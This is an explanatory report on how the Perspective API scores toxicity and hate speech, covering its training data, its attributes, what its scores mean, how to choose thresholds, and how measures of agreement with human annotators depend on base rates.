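# How accurately the Perspective API scores hate speech, and whether its scores can validate human annotation

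## What Perspective measures and what hate speech annotators are asked

Perspective API is a free web service that scores written comments for toxicity and related qualities such as insult and threat. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, developed it with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team and opened it to outside users in 2017. Publishers and platforms use the scores to sort comments for moderators. Researchers use the scores to estimate how much hate speech a collection of posts contains, or to check the labels human annotators gave those posts.

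Hate speech is, roughly, speech that attacks or demeans people because of a group characteristic such as race, religion or gender. Perspective has no score called "hate speech". Its main score is for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines by rudeness and the effect on a conversation, whether or not a group is targeted. Some of the disagreement between Perspective scores and hate speech labels will therefore come from the difference in what they measure.

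### Origins and users

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the Perspective project to a meeting between Jigsaw's Conversation AI group and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. The group concluded that abuse makes people give up on conversations, which explains why the definition of toxicity mentions people leaving. The New York Times shared 16 million moderated comments with the project. El País used Perspective to warn commenters about a message, and the comment platform Coral, which served nearly 50 publishers, built it into its moderation tools.

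*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) puts the Perspective API's peak traffic at 500 million requests a day and finds 241 papers that use or study the API. Its last day is 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### The six attributes

Perspective scores text on qualities that Jigsaw calls attributes. Six attributes reached production status, meaning Jigsaw considered them tested well enough for real use. The table paraphrases the one-sentence definitions that *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020) collected from Jigsaw.

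| Attribute | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to drive people out of a discussion |
| Severe Toxicity | Very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful comments, or ones otherwise very likely to make a user leave or fall silent |
| Identity Attack | Negative or hateful comments aimed at someone because of their identity |
| Insult | Insulting, inflammatory or negative comments about a person or a group |
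| Profanity | Swearing and other obscene language |
| Threat | A stated intention to inflict pain, injury or violence on a person or a group |

A seventh attribute, Sexually Explicit, was still experimental when Rieder and Skop wrote. Eight more came from the New York Times archive, one of which estimates how likely a moderator is to reject a comment. They reflect the newspaper's own moderation practice, including its handling of spam and incoherence, and have little to do with hate speech.

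One text can score high on several attributes, but how the attributes relate to one another is less clear. In the Wikipedia comments that Jigsaw released for a public competition, labels such as insult and threat were supposed to be subtypes of toxicity, yet Fortuna and colleagues counted 301 comments with the insult label and 54 with the identity hate label that lacked the toxic label.

### From a text to a score

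A request to Perspective contains a piece of text and the attributes to score, such as Toxicity in the sample request in Google's *Get started with Perspective API*. The request can also specify the language; otherwise, the server detects it. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists 18 supported languages. The response contains a summary score between 0 and 1 for each attribute and, for some attributes, a score for each sentence.

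The models do not use context. A caller can attach the article or the earlier comment, but this has no effect, according to ModsysML, a moderation software project that reproduces parts of Jigsaw's developer documentation. Hartmann and colleagues, citing work by Talas and Hutchings, also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of an input, a limit missing from the published documentation. If so, a long post that turns hateful in its last paragraph is scored only on its opening.

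Perspective's score comes from supervised learning. Its developers gave a model many online comments that paid raters had judged, and adjusted the model until its outputs came close to the raters' judgements.

Jigsaw took the comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, the New York Times and other forums. Two large sets are public. One has about 160,000 Wikipedia comments. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) describes it as a random sample supplemented with comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked, to raise the number of toxic examples. Even with these additions, only 15,362 comments are toxic, just under 10%. The other set has nearly two million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues released it as a test set in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text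 Classification* (2019). The production models were trained on more than these two sets. Conversation AI says on its project page that some contributors did not want their comments published, so outsiders cannot reconstruct the full training data.

Crowd workers then rated each comment without seeing the conversation around it. They rated Toxicity on a four-point scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic", and answered yes or no for attributes such as insult, threat and identity-based attack. Rieder and Skop report at least ten workers per comment for the early data, but the documentation that ModsysML copied gives three to ten. Jigsaw used the share of raters who saw an attribute in a comment as its label, so a comment that six of ten raters called toxic was labeled 0.6.

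The raters had worked through examples with "correct" answers before they started, so they were not a cross-section of readers. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), a study from Google and Jigsaw, describes one such test. Candidates answered 50 screening questions, read an explanation after each wrong answer, and had to keep their accuracy at 75% or above. That was the procedure for one study, and the production raters may have had a different one, but screening of this kind selects people who already apply Jigsaw's idea of toxicity or can pick it up quickly.

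The early production models turned each word into a list of numbers representing its meaning and fed the sequence to a neural network. They gave high scores to harmless sentences containing words such as "gay" because those words appeared so often in abusive comments. Jigsaw responded by adding Wikipedia articles with those words to the training data as non-toxic examples.

### The multilingual model

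In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) at Jigsaw and Google describe a replacement design, a single model for many languages that reads text as raw bytes instead of looking up words in a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the model assigns weights to blocks of one to four bytes and passes on the weighted mixture. It learns its own word pieces this way, which helps with misspellings, emoji and comments that switch language halfway.

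The model first learned to restore missing stretches of text, about 20 bytes long on average. Half of this text came from a general multilingual web collection and half from a private store of about 4.6 billion comments and messages, some of which users had sent to Perspective for scoring. The model then learned from 38 million records with human toxicity labels, most of them in English. These records also came from live traffic. Callers could opt out with a setting called "doNotStore", so a benchmark that researchers sent to the service without that setting could have ended up in the training data.

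The new model reached an AUC of 0.977 on English comments from Perspective's own traffic, compared with 0.974 for the version then in use. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The new model improved mostly in other languages.

Jigsaw put the larger version of the model into service on 9 December 2021, but only for ten new languages. English was still on the older system, and Lees and colleagues wrote only that they planned to move the remaining languages over time. Researchers who cite the Lees paper to describe the model behind their English scores may therefore be citing the wrong model, at least for scores from around the launch.

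### What the raters were told

Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make someone leave the discussion. The rating instructions, which Rieder and Skop quote, were broader. They described a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "comment or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave", so either condition was enough. Hartmann and colleagues regard this as a mismatch between what users read and what the model learned, and the wording of the two texts supports them. Conversation AI's own page also uses the looser version, describing the score as similarity to comments that people called toxic "or likely to make them leave".

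The difference changes which comments count. A crude joke among friends that would drive nobody away does not meet the public definition, but a rater could tag it for rudeness alone. A rater could also tag a calm remark that members of some group do not belong in the discussion, even without a rude word, because it might make those members leave. The wider instructions therefore include some polite hate speech that a narrow reading of "rude" would exclude. Jigsaw's label does not include the reason for a rating, so it is unknown how often raters tagged comments because they might make someone leave.

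Hartmann and colleagues also doubt the assumption that toxicity makes people leave. They cite research in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, so toxicity may keep some readers. This is a fair objection to the theory, though total time on a feed doesn't show whether the target of an insult stays in a particular thread. In any case, the raters guessed whether a comment would make people leave, without observing whether anyone did.

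### What a score means

Jigsaw presents a Perspective score as the likely share of readers who would see an attribute, such as toxicity, in the text. According to the documentation that ModsysML copied, a Toxicity score of 0.9 means that nine in ten people would consider the comment toxic. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* describes the public data in the same way, with a prediction of 70% corresponding to seven of ten raters seeing the attribute.

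Hartmann and colleagues reject this reading. They say the score does not match the prevalence of toxic text, its severity, or agreement among annotators. They cite a 2017 Jigsaw document, according to which scores are normalised against a dataset that is half toxic and half non-toxic, a balance hardly any real collection has.

Perspective's scores don't measure severity, and Jigsaw itself describes them as likelihoods. According to *Beyond Toxic* (2023), a comparison of toxicity datasets, the label in Jigsaw's data is the fraction of annotators who chose either "toxic" or "very toxic", with both answers counted equally. A mildly rude comment therefore gets 1.0 if every annotator marks it "toxic", while a vicious one gets only 0.5 if half of them fail to understand it.

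Normalisation would matter a good deal for prevalence. Suppose a score *s* were a correct probability for a half-toxic collection, and a researcher applied it to a collection in which the share of toxic texts is *b*. If toxic texts look alike in both collections, and harmless ones too, the odds that a given text is toxic become

odds = *s* / (1 − *s*) × *b* / (1 − *b*).

For a score of 0.8, the first factor is 4. If one text in ten is toxic, roughly the share in the Wikipedia data, the second factor is 1/9. Multiplying them gives odds of 0.44, or a probability of 31%, well below the 80% implied by "eight readers in ten".

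This correction may not apply to the later models. The 2017 document dates from the service's first year, and the passages that ModsysML reproduces describe labels made from rater shares without mentioning normalisation. The critics therefore seem to go too far on annotator agreement, because the labels encode agreement and the model is trained to predict it. They are right that this training doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. Neural networks often give overconfident or underconfident scores, and the only way to find out is to check whether, for example, about 70% of annotators object to texts that score 0.7.

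Jigsaw's documentation gives the scores two meanings. It interprets 0.9 as a share of people, but it also advises moderators to look closely at scores between 0.3 and 0.7 because there "the model is uncertain". A score of 0.5 can come from a comment that divides readers or from one unlike anything in the training data. A researcher who wants to use middling scores as evidence that humans find a text ambiguous cannot tell from the score alone which case applies.

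### What hate speech annotators are asked

Hate speech annotators work from other instructions, which differ between projects. Davidson and colleagues, who published a widely used collection of tweets in 2017, define hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to derogate, humiliate or insult its members. Their annotators labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive language or neither. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) reports that these annotators were told to judge the whole tweet and its likely context, however offensive a particular word might be.

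The guidelines for HatEval, a 2019 competition on detecting hatred against immigrants and women, are more detailed. They include claims that link a person's origin to intelligence or crime, and statements that deny a group's social standing, whether or not the wording is rude. Waseem and Hovy's 2016 criteria are broader still and include criticism of a minority without a well-founded argument.

Toraman and colleagues compiled a collection of 100,000 tweets. *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification* (2024) summarises its rules. A tweet is hateful if it targets, threatens or incites violence against people because of an identifiable trait, but merely "offensive" if it insults or humiliates a group. This is nearly the opposite of Davidson's rule, which treats an insult to the members of a group as a standard case of hate speech.

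Four invented sentences show how the definitions can give different verdicts. "Ruritanians" stands for any immigrant group, and each verdict is based on the wording of the definition.

| Text | Toxicity (public definition) | Davidson | HatEval | Toraman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What a stupid article. Did a child write this?" | Toxic | Offensive at most | Not hateful | Offensive |
| "Ruritanians are charming, but they are not suited to jobs that involve thinking." | Doubtful | Hateful | Hateful | Offensive |
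| "Ruritanians are idiots." | Toxic | Hateful | Hateful | Offensive |
| "Someone should slap every Ruritanian who moves here." | Toxic | Hateful | Hateful | Hateful |

The first sentence is toxic but is not hate speech. The polite one about jobs is hateful under two of the three hate speech definitions, though it contains no abusive word, and text like it is likely to get a low toxicity score. Such text can be common. In *THOS* (2023), a set of tweets labeled separately for hateful and offensive content, about 55% of the hate speech contained no offensive language. This figure depends on how the annotators judged what was hateful and what was offensive, so it should not be applied to other collections.

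Text can also be toxic without being hateful. *Beyond Toxic* reports that 77.4% of the Davidson tweets are offensive, 5.8% hateful and 16.8% neither. A scorer that flagged every offensive and every hateful tweet there and nothing else would be close to perfect as a toxicity detector. It would also find all the hate speech, but only 5.8 of every 83.2 flagged tweets, or 7%, would be hateful. A study that reported this 7% as Perspective's error would be faulting it for detecting toxicity, which is what it was built to do.

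Fortuna and colleagues tested how interchangeable six such datasets are. They represented each message as a point in a space of word meanings, averaged the points for each label, and measured the distances between the averages. The average for hate speech in Davidson's dataset was near HatEval's but farther from Waseem and Hovy's, which shows that the same label covers different text in different datasets.

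They then ran Perspective's Toxicity score on each category, with harmless messages from the same dataset for contrast. F1, which combines precision and recall, was highest for general toxicity and offensive language. For hate speech, it was higher on the Davidson tweets than on HatEval, and lowest on the Wikipedia comments. Definitions explain only part of this. F1 also falls when a category is rare, because the same number of false alarms weighs more against fewer correct hits. Identity hate is rare in the Wikipedia data, while harmless tweets are scarce in Davidson's. The ranking is therefore good evidence that results from one dataset do not transfer to another, but weak evidence about which definition suits Perspective best.

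Lees and colleagues found the same difference when they tested Perspective on the HatEval tweets, which they noted had been labelled to a different standard. Without any extra training, the existing service reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 for hateful and for harmless tweets) of 52.0 out of 100, and the larger new model reached 55.1. The best result they list for a model trained on those tweets was only 56.4, so the low score reflects the test as much as Perspective.

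### Toxicity or Identity Attack

Of the six attributes, Identity Attack is the closest to hate speech. Its definition, unlike Toxicity's, requires that a comment attack someone because of who they are. The invented sentence about the stupid article should therefore score high on Toxicity and low on Identity Attack, which is what a hate speech researcher wants. The word distances also give some support. Identity hate in the Wikipedia data was the category closest to Davidson's hate speech, but it was closer to the insults and obscenities in its own dataset than to hate speech in other datasets.

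Hartmann and colleagues describe some published studies that use Identity Attack as a stand-in for hate speech, usually acknowledging the gap, and others that ask about hate speech but measure it with the Toxicity score without mentioning that the two differ. Readers of the latter studies cannot tell whether a rise in "hate speech" means more attacks on minorities or more swearing about football. The name of the attribute therefore belongs in the methods section, next to the definition that the human annotators used.

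Identity Attack may still not match what annotators were asked to label. Jigsaw's one-sentence definition does not specify what counts as an identity, such as whether a political party or a profession qualifies, and its word "negative" sets a lower bar than hatred. The targets can also differ. HatEval's annotators labelled hatred against immigrants and women, so a tweet that attacks Christians could correctly get both a high Identity Attack score and a "not hateful" label.

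## Choosing a threshold and measuring agreement with human labels

Perspective returns a numeric score, while annotators assign categories, so a researcher comparing the two has to pick a threshold, the score above which a text counts as toxic or hateful. Agreement between the same scores and human labels can be high or low depending on the threshold, the measure of agreement and the base rate, which is the share of texts in the sample that are hateful.

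### The basic procedure

The sample should come from the collection the researcher wants to study, because a threshold that works for newspaper comments may not work for tweets. Annotators then label the sample using a written definition, without seeing the scores. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, withheld the scores, shuffled the tweets and did not tell annotators how the scores were distributed. An annotator who sees 0.92 next to a borderline tweet may lean towards "toxic", which would inflate the measured agreement.

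Next, the researcher splits the labelled texts at random into a development set and a test set. The researcher tries out thresholds on the development set, keeps the one that suits the purpose, then applies it once to the test set and reports those results. Results from the development set overstate the scorer's performance, because the chosen threshold partly fits chance features of those texts. *Sadness, Anger, or Anxiety* (2023), a study of Twitter replies, tried thresholds in steps of 0.1 and reports an accuracy of 0.95 for the best one, 0.6, on the same sample used to choose it. With so few candidates the overstatement is probably small, but it grows with the number of thresholds tried and shrinks with the size of the sample. A researcher who fixes the threshold in advance does not need the split.

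### The measures and what they hide

Most measures of agreement are calculated from four counts. True positives (TP) are texts that humans labeled hateful and the scorer flags, and false negatives (FN) are texts labeled hateful that it misses. False positives (FP) are texts labeled harmless that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are texts labeled harmless that it does not flag.

| Measure | Formula | What it hides |
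|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement, or accuracy | (TP + TN) / all texts | Missed hate speech, when nearly all texts are harmless |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | How much hate speech the scorer misses |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | How many harmless texts the scorer flags |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | How many false alarms there are for each correct flag |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | Whether the errors are mostly misses or mostly false alarms |
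| AUC | Share of hateful–harmless pairs in which the hateful text scores higher, with ties counting half | The base rate, and the results at the threshold in use |
| Average precision | Sum over *k* of (*R*ₖ − *R*ₖ₋₁) × *P*ₖ | The results at the threshold in use |
| Kappa | (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) | Which kind of error dominates, and how far the base rate affects the figure |
| Alpha | 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ | The same as kappa, and which labeller is the odd one out |

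F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and gives them equal weight, which may not suit the purpose. *Digital Guardians* (Weber, Huber and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of moderation tools on German reader comments, also reports F2, which favours recall. It does so because newspaper moderators who read every comment anyway would rather see some false alarms than miss hate speech.

AUC and average precision need no threshold. Lowering the threshold past one text at a time gives a precision *P*ₖ and a recall *R*ₖ at each step *k*, and average precision is the area under the curve they trace, computed as a sum over the steps. A scorer that ranks texts at random gets an AUC of 0.5 on any collection, but its average precision is about equal to the base rate. Average precision therefore means little without the base rate. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance on a test set where half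 the posts are hateful, but impressive where one in a hundred is.

Kappa subtracts the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance. *p*ₒ is the raw agreement. If humans call a share *h* of the texts hateful and the scorer flags a share *f*, the chance agreement is

*p*ₑ = *h* × *f* + (1 − *h*) × (1 − *f*).

Alpha is calculated from disagreement instead. *D*ₒ is the observed share of label pairs on the same text that differ, and *D*ₑ is the share that would differ if someone shuffled all the labels across all the texts. Alpha allows any number of labellers and missing labels, which makes it convenient for crowdsourced labelling. Both measures are 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for chance-level agreement.

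A kappa measures agreement between particular labellers, so it matters which ones were compared. In *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023), two coders labelled 200 posts from the social network Parler and reached a kappa of 0.7. This kappa measures how far the coders agreed with each other and is calculated without Perspective's scores, but the paper presents it as substantial agreement with Perspective.

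### The same scorer at two base rates

In an evaluation on Civil Comments, Perspective flagged 79.1% of hateful posts and 3.3% of harmless ones. A scorer with these rates could be run on two collections of 20,000 posts. Half the posts in the first collection are hateful, as in many test sets. In the second, 0.7% are hateful, a plausible share for ordinary social media.

The second collection contains 140 hateful and 19,860 harmless posts. The scorer flags 0.791 × 140, or about 111, of the hateful posts and 0.033 × 19,860, or about 655, of the harmless ones, so 14% of its 766 flags are correct. Raw agreement is (111 + 19,205) / 20,000, or 0.9658. Humans label 0.7% of the posts hateful and the scorer flags 3.83%, so chance agreement is 0.007 × 0.0383 + 0.993 × 0.9617, or 0.9552. Kappa is then (0.9658 − 0.9552) / (1 − 0.9552), or 0.24.

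| | Half hateful | 0.7% hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts flagged | 7,910 of 10,000 | 111 of 140 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 330 of 10,000 | 655 of 19,860 |
| Precision | 96% | 14% |
| F1 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| Raw agreement | 88% | 97% |
| Kappa | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Alpha | 0.76 | 0.23 |

The scorer has not changed, and neither have its recall and false positive rate. Precision has collapsed because there are now 142 harmless posts for every hateful one, and 3.3% of a very large number is still a lot. In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *q*,

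precision = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *q*).

This scorer's precision reaches 50% only when at least 4% of posts are hateful. The formula works only if hateful posts are as easy to identify in one collection as in the other, and the same is true of harmless posts. That is often doubtful when the collections come from different places.

Raw agreement goes up while nearly every other measure goes down. It is close to useless here because a scorer that flagged nothing would agree with the humans on 99.3% of the posts and have a kappa of 0. So 97% agreement on ordinary posts is weak evidence that a scorer matches human labels.

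Kappa drops from 0.76 to 0.24 because the base rate changes, not because the scorer becomes worse at telling hateful posts from harmless ones. Recall and the false positive rate together, or the AUC, measure that ability. But a researcher who plans to treat the 766 flagged posts as hate speech would be including many harmless ones, which is why precision and kappa are both low. Published kappas from collections with different base rates are not comparable unless the calculation accounts for that difference.

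### Random samples and score bands

A random sample has the same mix of texts as the collection, so all the measures can be estimated directly from it, but it contains few hateful posts. At a base rate of 0.7%, 1,000 random posts include about seven. If the scorer finds six of the seven, its recall could plausibly be from about 50% to 97%. Annotators would have to label more than 14,000 posts to find 100 hateful ones.

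Many researchers save labour by dividing the scale into equal score bands and sampling the same number of posts from each. Vidgen and colleagues took 50 tweets from each of 20 bands. This gives plenty of high-scoring posts, but the sample no longer resembles the collection. To correct for this, researchers must weight each labelled post by the number of posts it represents, which is *N* / *n* if its band contains *N* posts and annotators labelled *n* of them. They then add up the weights instead of counting posts to get TP, FP, FN and TN, and apply the usual formulas.

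Hua, Ristenpart and Naaman (2020), in *Towards Measuring Adversarial Twitter Interactions against Candidates in the US Midterm Elections*, used ten tweets from each of ten score bands. Annotators labeled 44 of the 100 tweets adversarial, meaning intended to hurt, embarrass or humiliate someone. At a threshold of 0.7, the paper reports a precision of 90%, a recall of 61% and an F1 of 0.73. These figures match the raw counts of 30 flagged tweets, 27 of them adversarial, and 17 adversarial tweets missed.

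Weighting the bands by their share of all replies would have changed the recall considerably. *Characterizing Twitter Users Who Engage in Adversarial Interactions against Political Candidates* (Hua, Naaman and Ristenpart, 2020), a companion paper on replies from the same election, reports that 14% of replies scored above 0.7, compared with 30% of the band sample. The three bands above 0.7 hold similar shares of the replies, so precision stays near 90%, and correct flags make up about 12.6% of all replies. The 17 missed tweets came from the lower bands, which hold the other 86% of replies. If the misses were spread evenly over those bands, another 21% of all replies were adversarial, and recall was about 38%. If all 17 scored between 0.5 and 0.7, recall was about 51%. The two papers cover slightly different sets of tweets, so this correction is rough, but the unweighted recall of 61% looks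 too high.

Weighted estimates can be unreliable at the bottom of the scale, where each labeled post may stand for hundreds of others. Suppose 18,000 of 20,000 posts score below 0.1 and annotators label 50 of them. Each labeled post then has a weight of 360, so a single hateful one would count as 360 missed posts, more than twice the 140 hateful posts that a base rate of 0.7% implies for the whole set. If annotators find none, the estimate for that band is zero, which may be just as wrong. Researchers who care about recall should therefore use most of their labels on low-scoring posts.

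In a band sample, the share of hateful posts within a narrow band needs no weighting, because it doesn't depend on how many posts came from the other bands. For this reason, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports Perspective's accuracy band by band and calls overall accuracy and precision misleading for its sample. Its participants found fewer toxic comments than benign ones in nearly every band, and about as many in the highest band. AUC does depend on how many posts came from each band, so the 0.899 that Vidgen and colleagues report applies to an artificial collection in which every score is equally common.

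Labeling a random sample of flagged posts takes less work and estimates precision at the real base rate. Hua and colleagues also did this, with seven sets of 100 flagged tweets, and found that about 95% were adversarial. This is much stronger evidence of their threshold's precision than the 30 flagged tweets in the band sample, but it doesn't improve the estimate of recall.

### A careful validation on Twitter

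Saveski, Roy and Roy (2021), in *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter*, needed toxicity labels for 58.5 million tweets and tested Perspective before relying on it. For the test, they drew 3,000 tweets at random from the first five months of their collection of conversations around American news outlets, and checked that Perspective scores had the same distribution in the sample as in the whole collection.

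Saveski and colleagues had crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk label the tweets as "toxic" or "nontoxic" in batches of five. They gave the workers Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity and varied the order of the two answers between batches. Three workers judged each tweet, and the majority decided the label. Agreement between the workers was fairly low (alpha = 0.32).

Saveski and colleagues used 600 tweets to choose a threshold of 0.531, which balanced precision and recall. On the other 2,400 tweets, this threshold gave an accuracy of 0.82 and an F1 of 0.63, and the AUC was 0.86. On the test tweets where all three workers agreed, accuracy rose to 0.91, F1 to 0.73 and AUC to 0.95.

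An accuracy of 0.82 makes Perspective's agreement with the human labels look stronger than it is. If precision and recall were also balanced on the test set, the published figures imply that the majority called about 24% of the tweets toxic, so a scorer that flagged nothing would have had an accuracy of 0.76. Under the same assumption, Perspective's kappa with the majority label would be about 0.5, and more than a third of the tweets it flagged would be false alarms.

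A change in the base rate alone cannot raise the AUC, so the higher AUC on unanimous tweets shows that Perspective did best on the tweets that people found easy. Some of its apparent errors on the rest are probably errors in the labels, since a two-to-one vote among workers with an alpha of 0.32 could easily go the other way with three new workers. But the 0.95 isn't Perspective's AUC with only the label noise removed, because leaving out contested tweets also leaves out the sarcasm and veiled insults that are hard for everyone. The rest of the study's 58.5 million tweets still include them.

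Saveski and colleagues' validation shows that the scores ranked toxic tweets above nontoxic ones fairly well, in the material they studied and by their definition of toxicity. They also applied the threshold to conversations around candidates in the 2018 midterm elections, though none of their labelled tweets came from those conversations. The study is about toxicity, so it is not evidence that a threshold of 0.531 would identify hate speech.

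### A quick check on TikTok

Biswas, Javadian Sabet and Lin (2025) report much better figures in *Manual validation of toxicity detection*, an appendix to their study of toxic politics on TikTok in the 2024 US election. Two annotators labelled the transcripts of 100 random videos as toxic or not, then settled their differences by discussion. Biswas and colleagues counted a transcript as toxic according to Perspective if its score was above the median of their dataset. Measured against the human labels, accuracy, precision, recall and F1 were all 92%.

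Half the dataset scores above the median by definition. The annotators evidently also called about half of the transcripts toxic, because otherwise agreement could not have been so high. If the published precision and recall are for the toxic class, they imply 46 correct flags, 46 correct passes, 4 false alarms and 4 misses, which would give a kappa of 0.84 between Perspective and the final labels. The kappa of 0.79 in the appendix is for agreement between the two annotators instead.

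This is decent evidence that the transcripts scoring in the upper half tended to be the ones these two people found toxic. With 100 videos, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 85% to 96%. A separate test set wasn't needed because the cutoff did not come from the human labels.

The figures do not support a threshold of 0.5 or 0.7, however, because Biswas and colleagues do not give the value of the median, which can be very low. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024) scored random tweets from European countries and found a median of 0.075 in the German-speaking countries and 0.023 in the others. The figures also provide little information about hate speech, which would be a small part of that toxic half. Biswas and colleagues also do not state in the appendix whether the annotators saw the scores while they worked.

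The TikTok study used the continuous scores in its analysis and needed a cutoff only for this check. An AUC would have suited the study better because it tests the whole ranking. The 92% is not evidence that Perspective works better on TikTok than on Twitter, because Saveski and colleagues got their 82% on Twitter with a different base rate, different labellers and a different way of setting the threshold.

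### Which threshold

Researchers give different accounts of Jigsaw's advice on thresholds. According to Weber and colleagues, Jigsaw recommends 0.7 to 0.9 for research. Vidgen and colleagues reported a recommendation of 0.8, and understood that Jigsaw rescaled its scores when the model changed so that 0.8 would remain a useful cutoff for moderation. *The Constant in HATE* (2024), a study of Reddit comments, uses 0.75 and attributes it to the documentation. *Toxicity Begets Toxicity* (2025), a study of political podcasts, takes 0.7 from a passage on supporting human moderators, then checks it against human annotation.

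Advice to moderators about thresholds does not carry over to a study that counts every post above 0.8 as toxic, because nobody in the study rechecks those posts. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* reports that Coral's comment software used 0.8 by default. When a comment scored above that, its writer first got a warning and a chance to revise it, and a moderator decided if the revised version still scored too high. With these checks, a false alarm took up only a minute of someone's time.

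Researchers have used thresholds from 0.2 to 0.9. Nogara and colleagues put the usual range at 0.5 to 0.7, and cite a study of YouTube comments that required 0.9 on Identity Attack. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), which scored about 20 million Hindi posts, counts a post as toxic above 0.2, because F1 was higher there than at 0.1. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) tested every attribute against crowd ratings of 16,000 comments, at thresholds 0.01 apart. Only Severe Toxicity reached a precision of 0.75, at a threshold of 0.9. The paper notes that the rated comments included too few harmless ones, so precision on ordinary Reddit comments could have been lower. The study checked precision again by hand on its final data.

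The choice of threshold can decide the result. Of the replies to American candidates that Hua and colleagues scored, 28% counted as adversarial at a threshold of 0.5, 14% at 0.7 and 4% at 0.9. Results for small groups are affected most. Vidgen and colleagues found that one British candidate, Ivan Lewis, received ten toxic tweets during the 2017 election campaign at a threshold of 0.7 and two at 0.8. The two thresholds also gave very different pictures of when the abuse happened.

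Weber and colleagues measured agreement at three thresholds on 1,592 German newspaper comments, of which 329 were hate speech under a broad definition that included insults and vulgar language. They flagged a comment if its score on any of the six attributes exceeded the threshold.

| Threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 45% | 47% | 0.46 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 28% | 0.38 | 81% |
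| 0.8 | 86% | 2% | 0.04 | 80% |

At a threshold of 0.8, which is within the range supposedly recommended for research, Perspective flagged six hateful comments and one harmless one, and missed 323 hateful ones. Accuracy hardly changed, because flagging nothing would have been 79% accurate. These counts imply a kappa of 0.03. A researcher who chose the threshold with the highest accuracy would have used 0.5 and missed nearly three quarters of the hate speech.

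A threshold that one team has validated may fail for another, even on similar texts. At a threshold of 0.7, Hua and colleagues' annotators agreed with 27 of 30 flags on tweets involving American candidates. In Vidgen and colleagues' sample of 1,000 tweets to British candidates, 300 scored above 0.7, but the annotator who found the most toxicity marked only 103 of the 1,000 as toxic. By that annotator's standard, at most about a third of the 300 flags were right. Judged by the majority of annotators, a tweet scoring about 0.7 had a 20% chance of being toxic. Hua's team asked about adversarial content and Vidgen's team about toxicity, and their annotators had different training, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap is due to the tweets.

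The right threshold also depends on what the flags are for. A researcher collecting examples to read closely can set it high and accept the misses. A researcher estimating how common hate speech is could choose the threshold where precision equals recall, because false alarms and misses are then equal in number and the total is correct. Totals for particular groups or months may still be wrong, because false alarms and misses may not be equal within each one. Repeating the analysis at other thresholds helps check comparisons between groups or months. Saveski and colleagues found the same patterns at 0.6 and 0.7 as at 0.531, which supports their findings about which conversations turn toxic more than it supports any estimate of how many do.

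Sometimes no threshold gives good agreement with human labels. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of congressional tweets in which F1 against human codes for political incivility did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold. An F1 that low can mean that incivility was rare or that the scores ranked the tweets badly, and the AUC would help to tell which.

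## How far human annotators agree with one another

Precision, recall and AUC all measure a scorer against human labels, which are assumed to be correct. If annotators often disagree, a different group would have produced different labels, and the scorer's measured accuracy would have changed too.

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) shows that scorers with different accuracy can agree equally often with annotators. Suppose annotators label 1,000 posts and get 900 right. A perfect scorer agrees with 900 of the labels. A scorer that repeats all 100 of the annotators' mistakes and makes 100 of its own also agrees with 900, but it is right about only 800 posts. So when annotators are 90% accurate, a scorer that agrees with 90% of their labels could be anywhere from 80% to 100% accurate. A researcher could correct for this if the scorer's mistakes were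 unrelated to the annotators'. That is a risky assumption for Perspective, because it was trained on crowd workers' labels and is often compared with labels from other crowd workers.

### Carelessness, unclear instructions and differences of view

Annotators may disagree because one of them misread the text, because the instructions don't cover the case, or because they have different views of what is hateful. Screening annotators and using more of them reduce the effect of careless reading, and better instructions cover the missing cases. Differences of view remain unless the instructions tell people to set their own views aside.

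Carelessness can be revealed when the same person labels the same text twice and gives different answers. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, found 100,696 repeat labels in Jigsaw's Civil Comments data. On comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, people contradicted their earlier answer 29% of the time. Random clicking would give about 50%, so most people stuck to their answer even on these closely divided comments. Some of the contradictions may reflect real uncertainty rather than carelessness.

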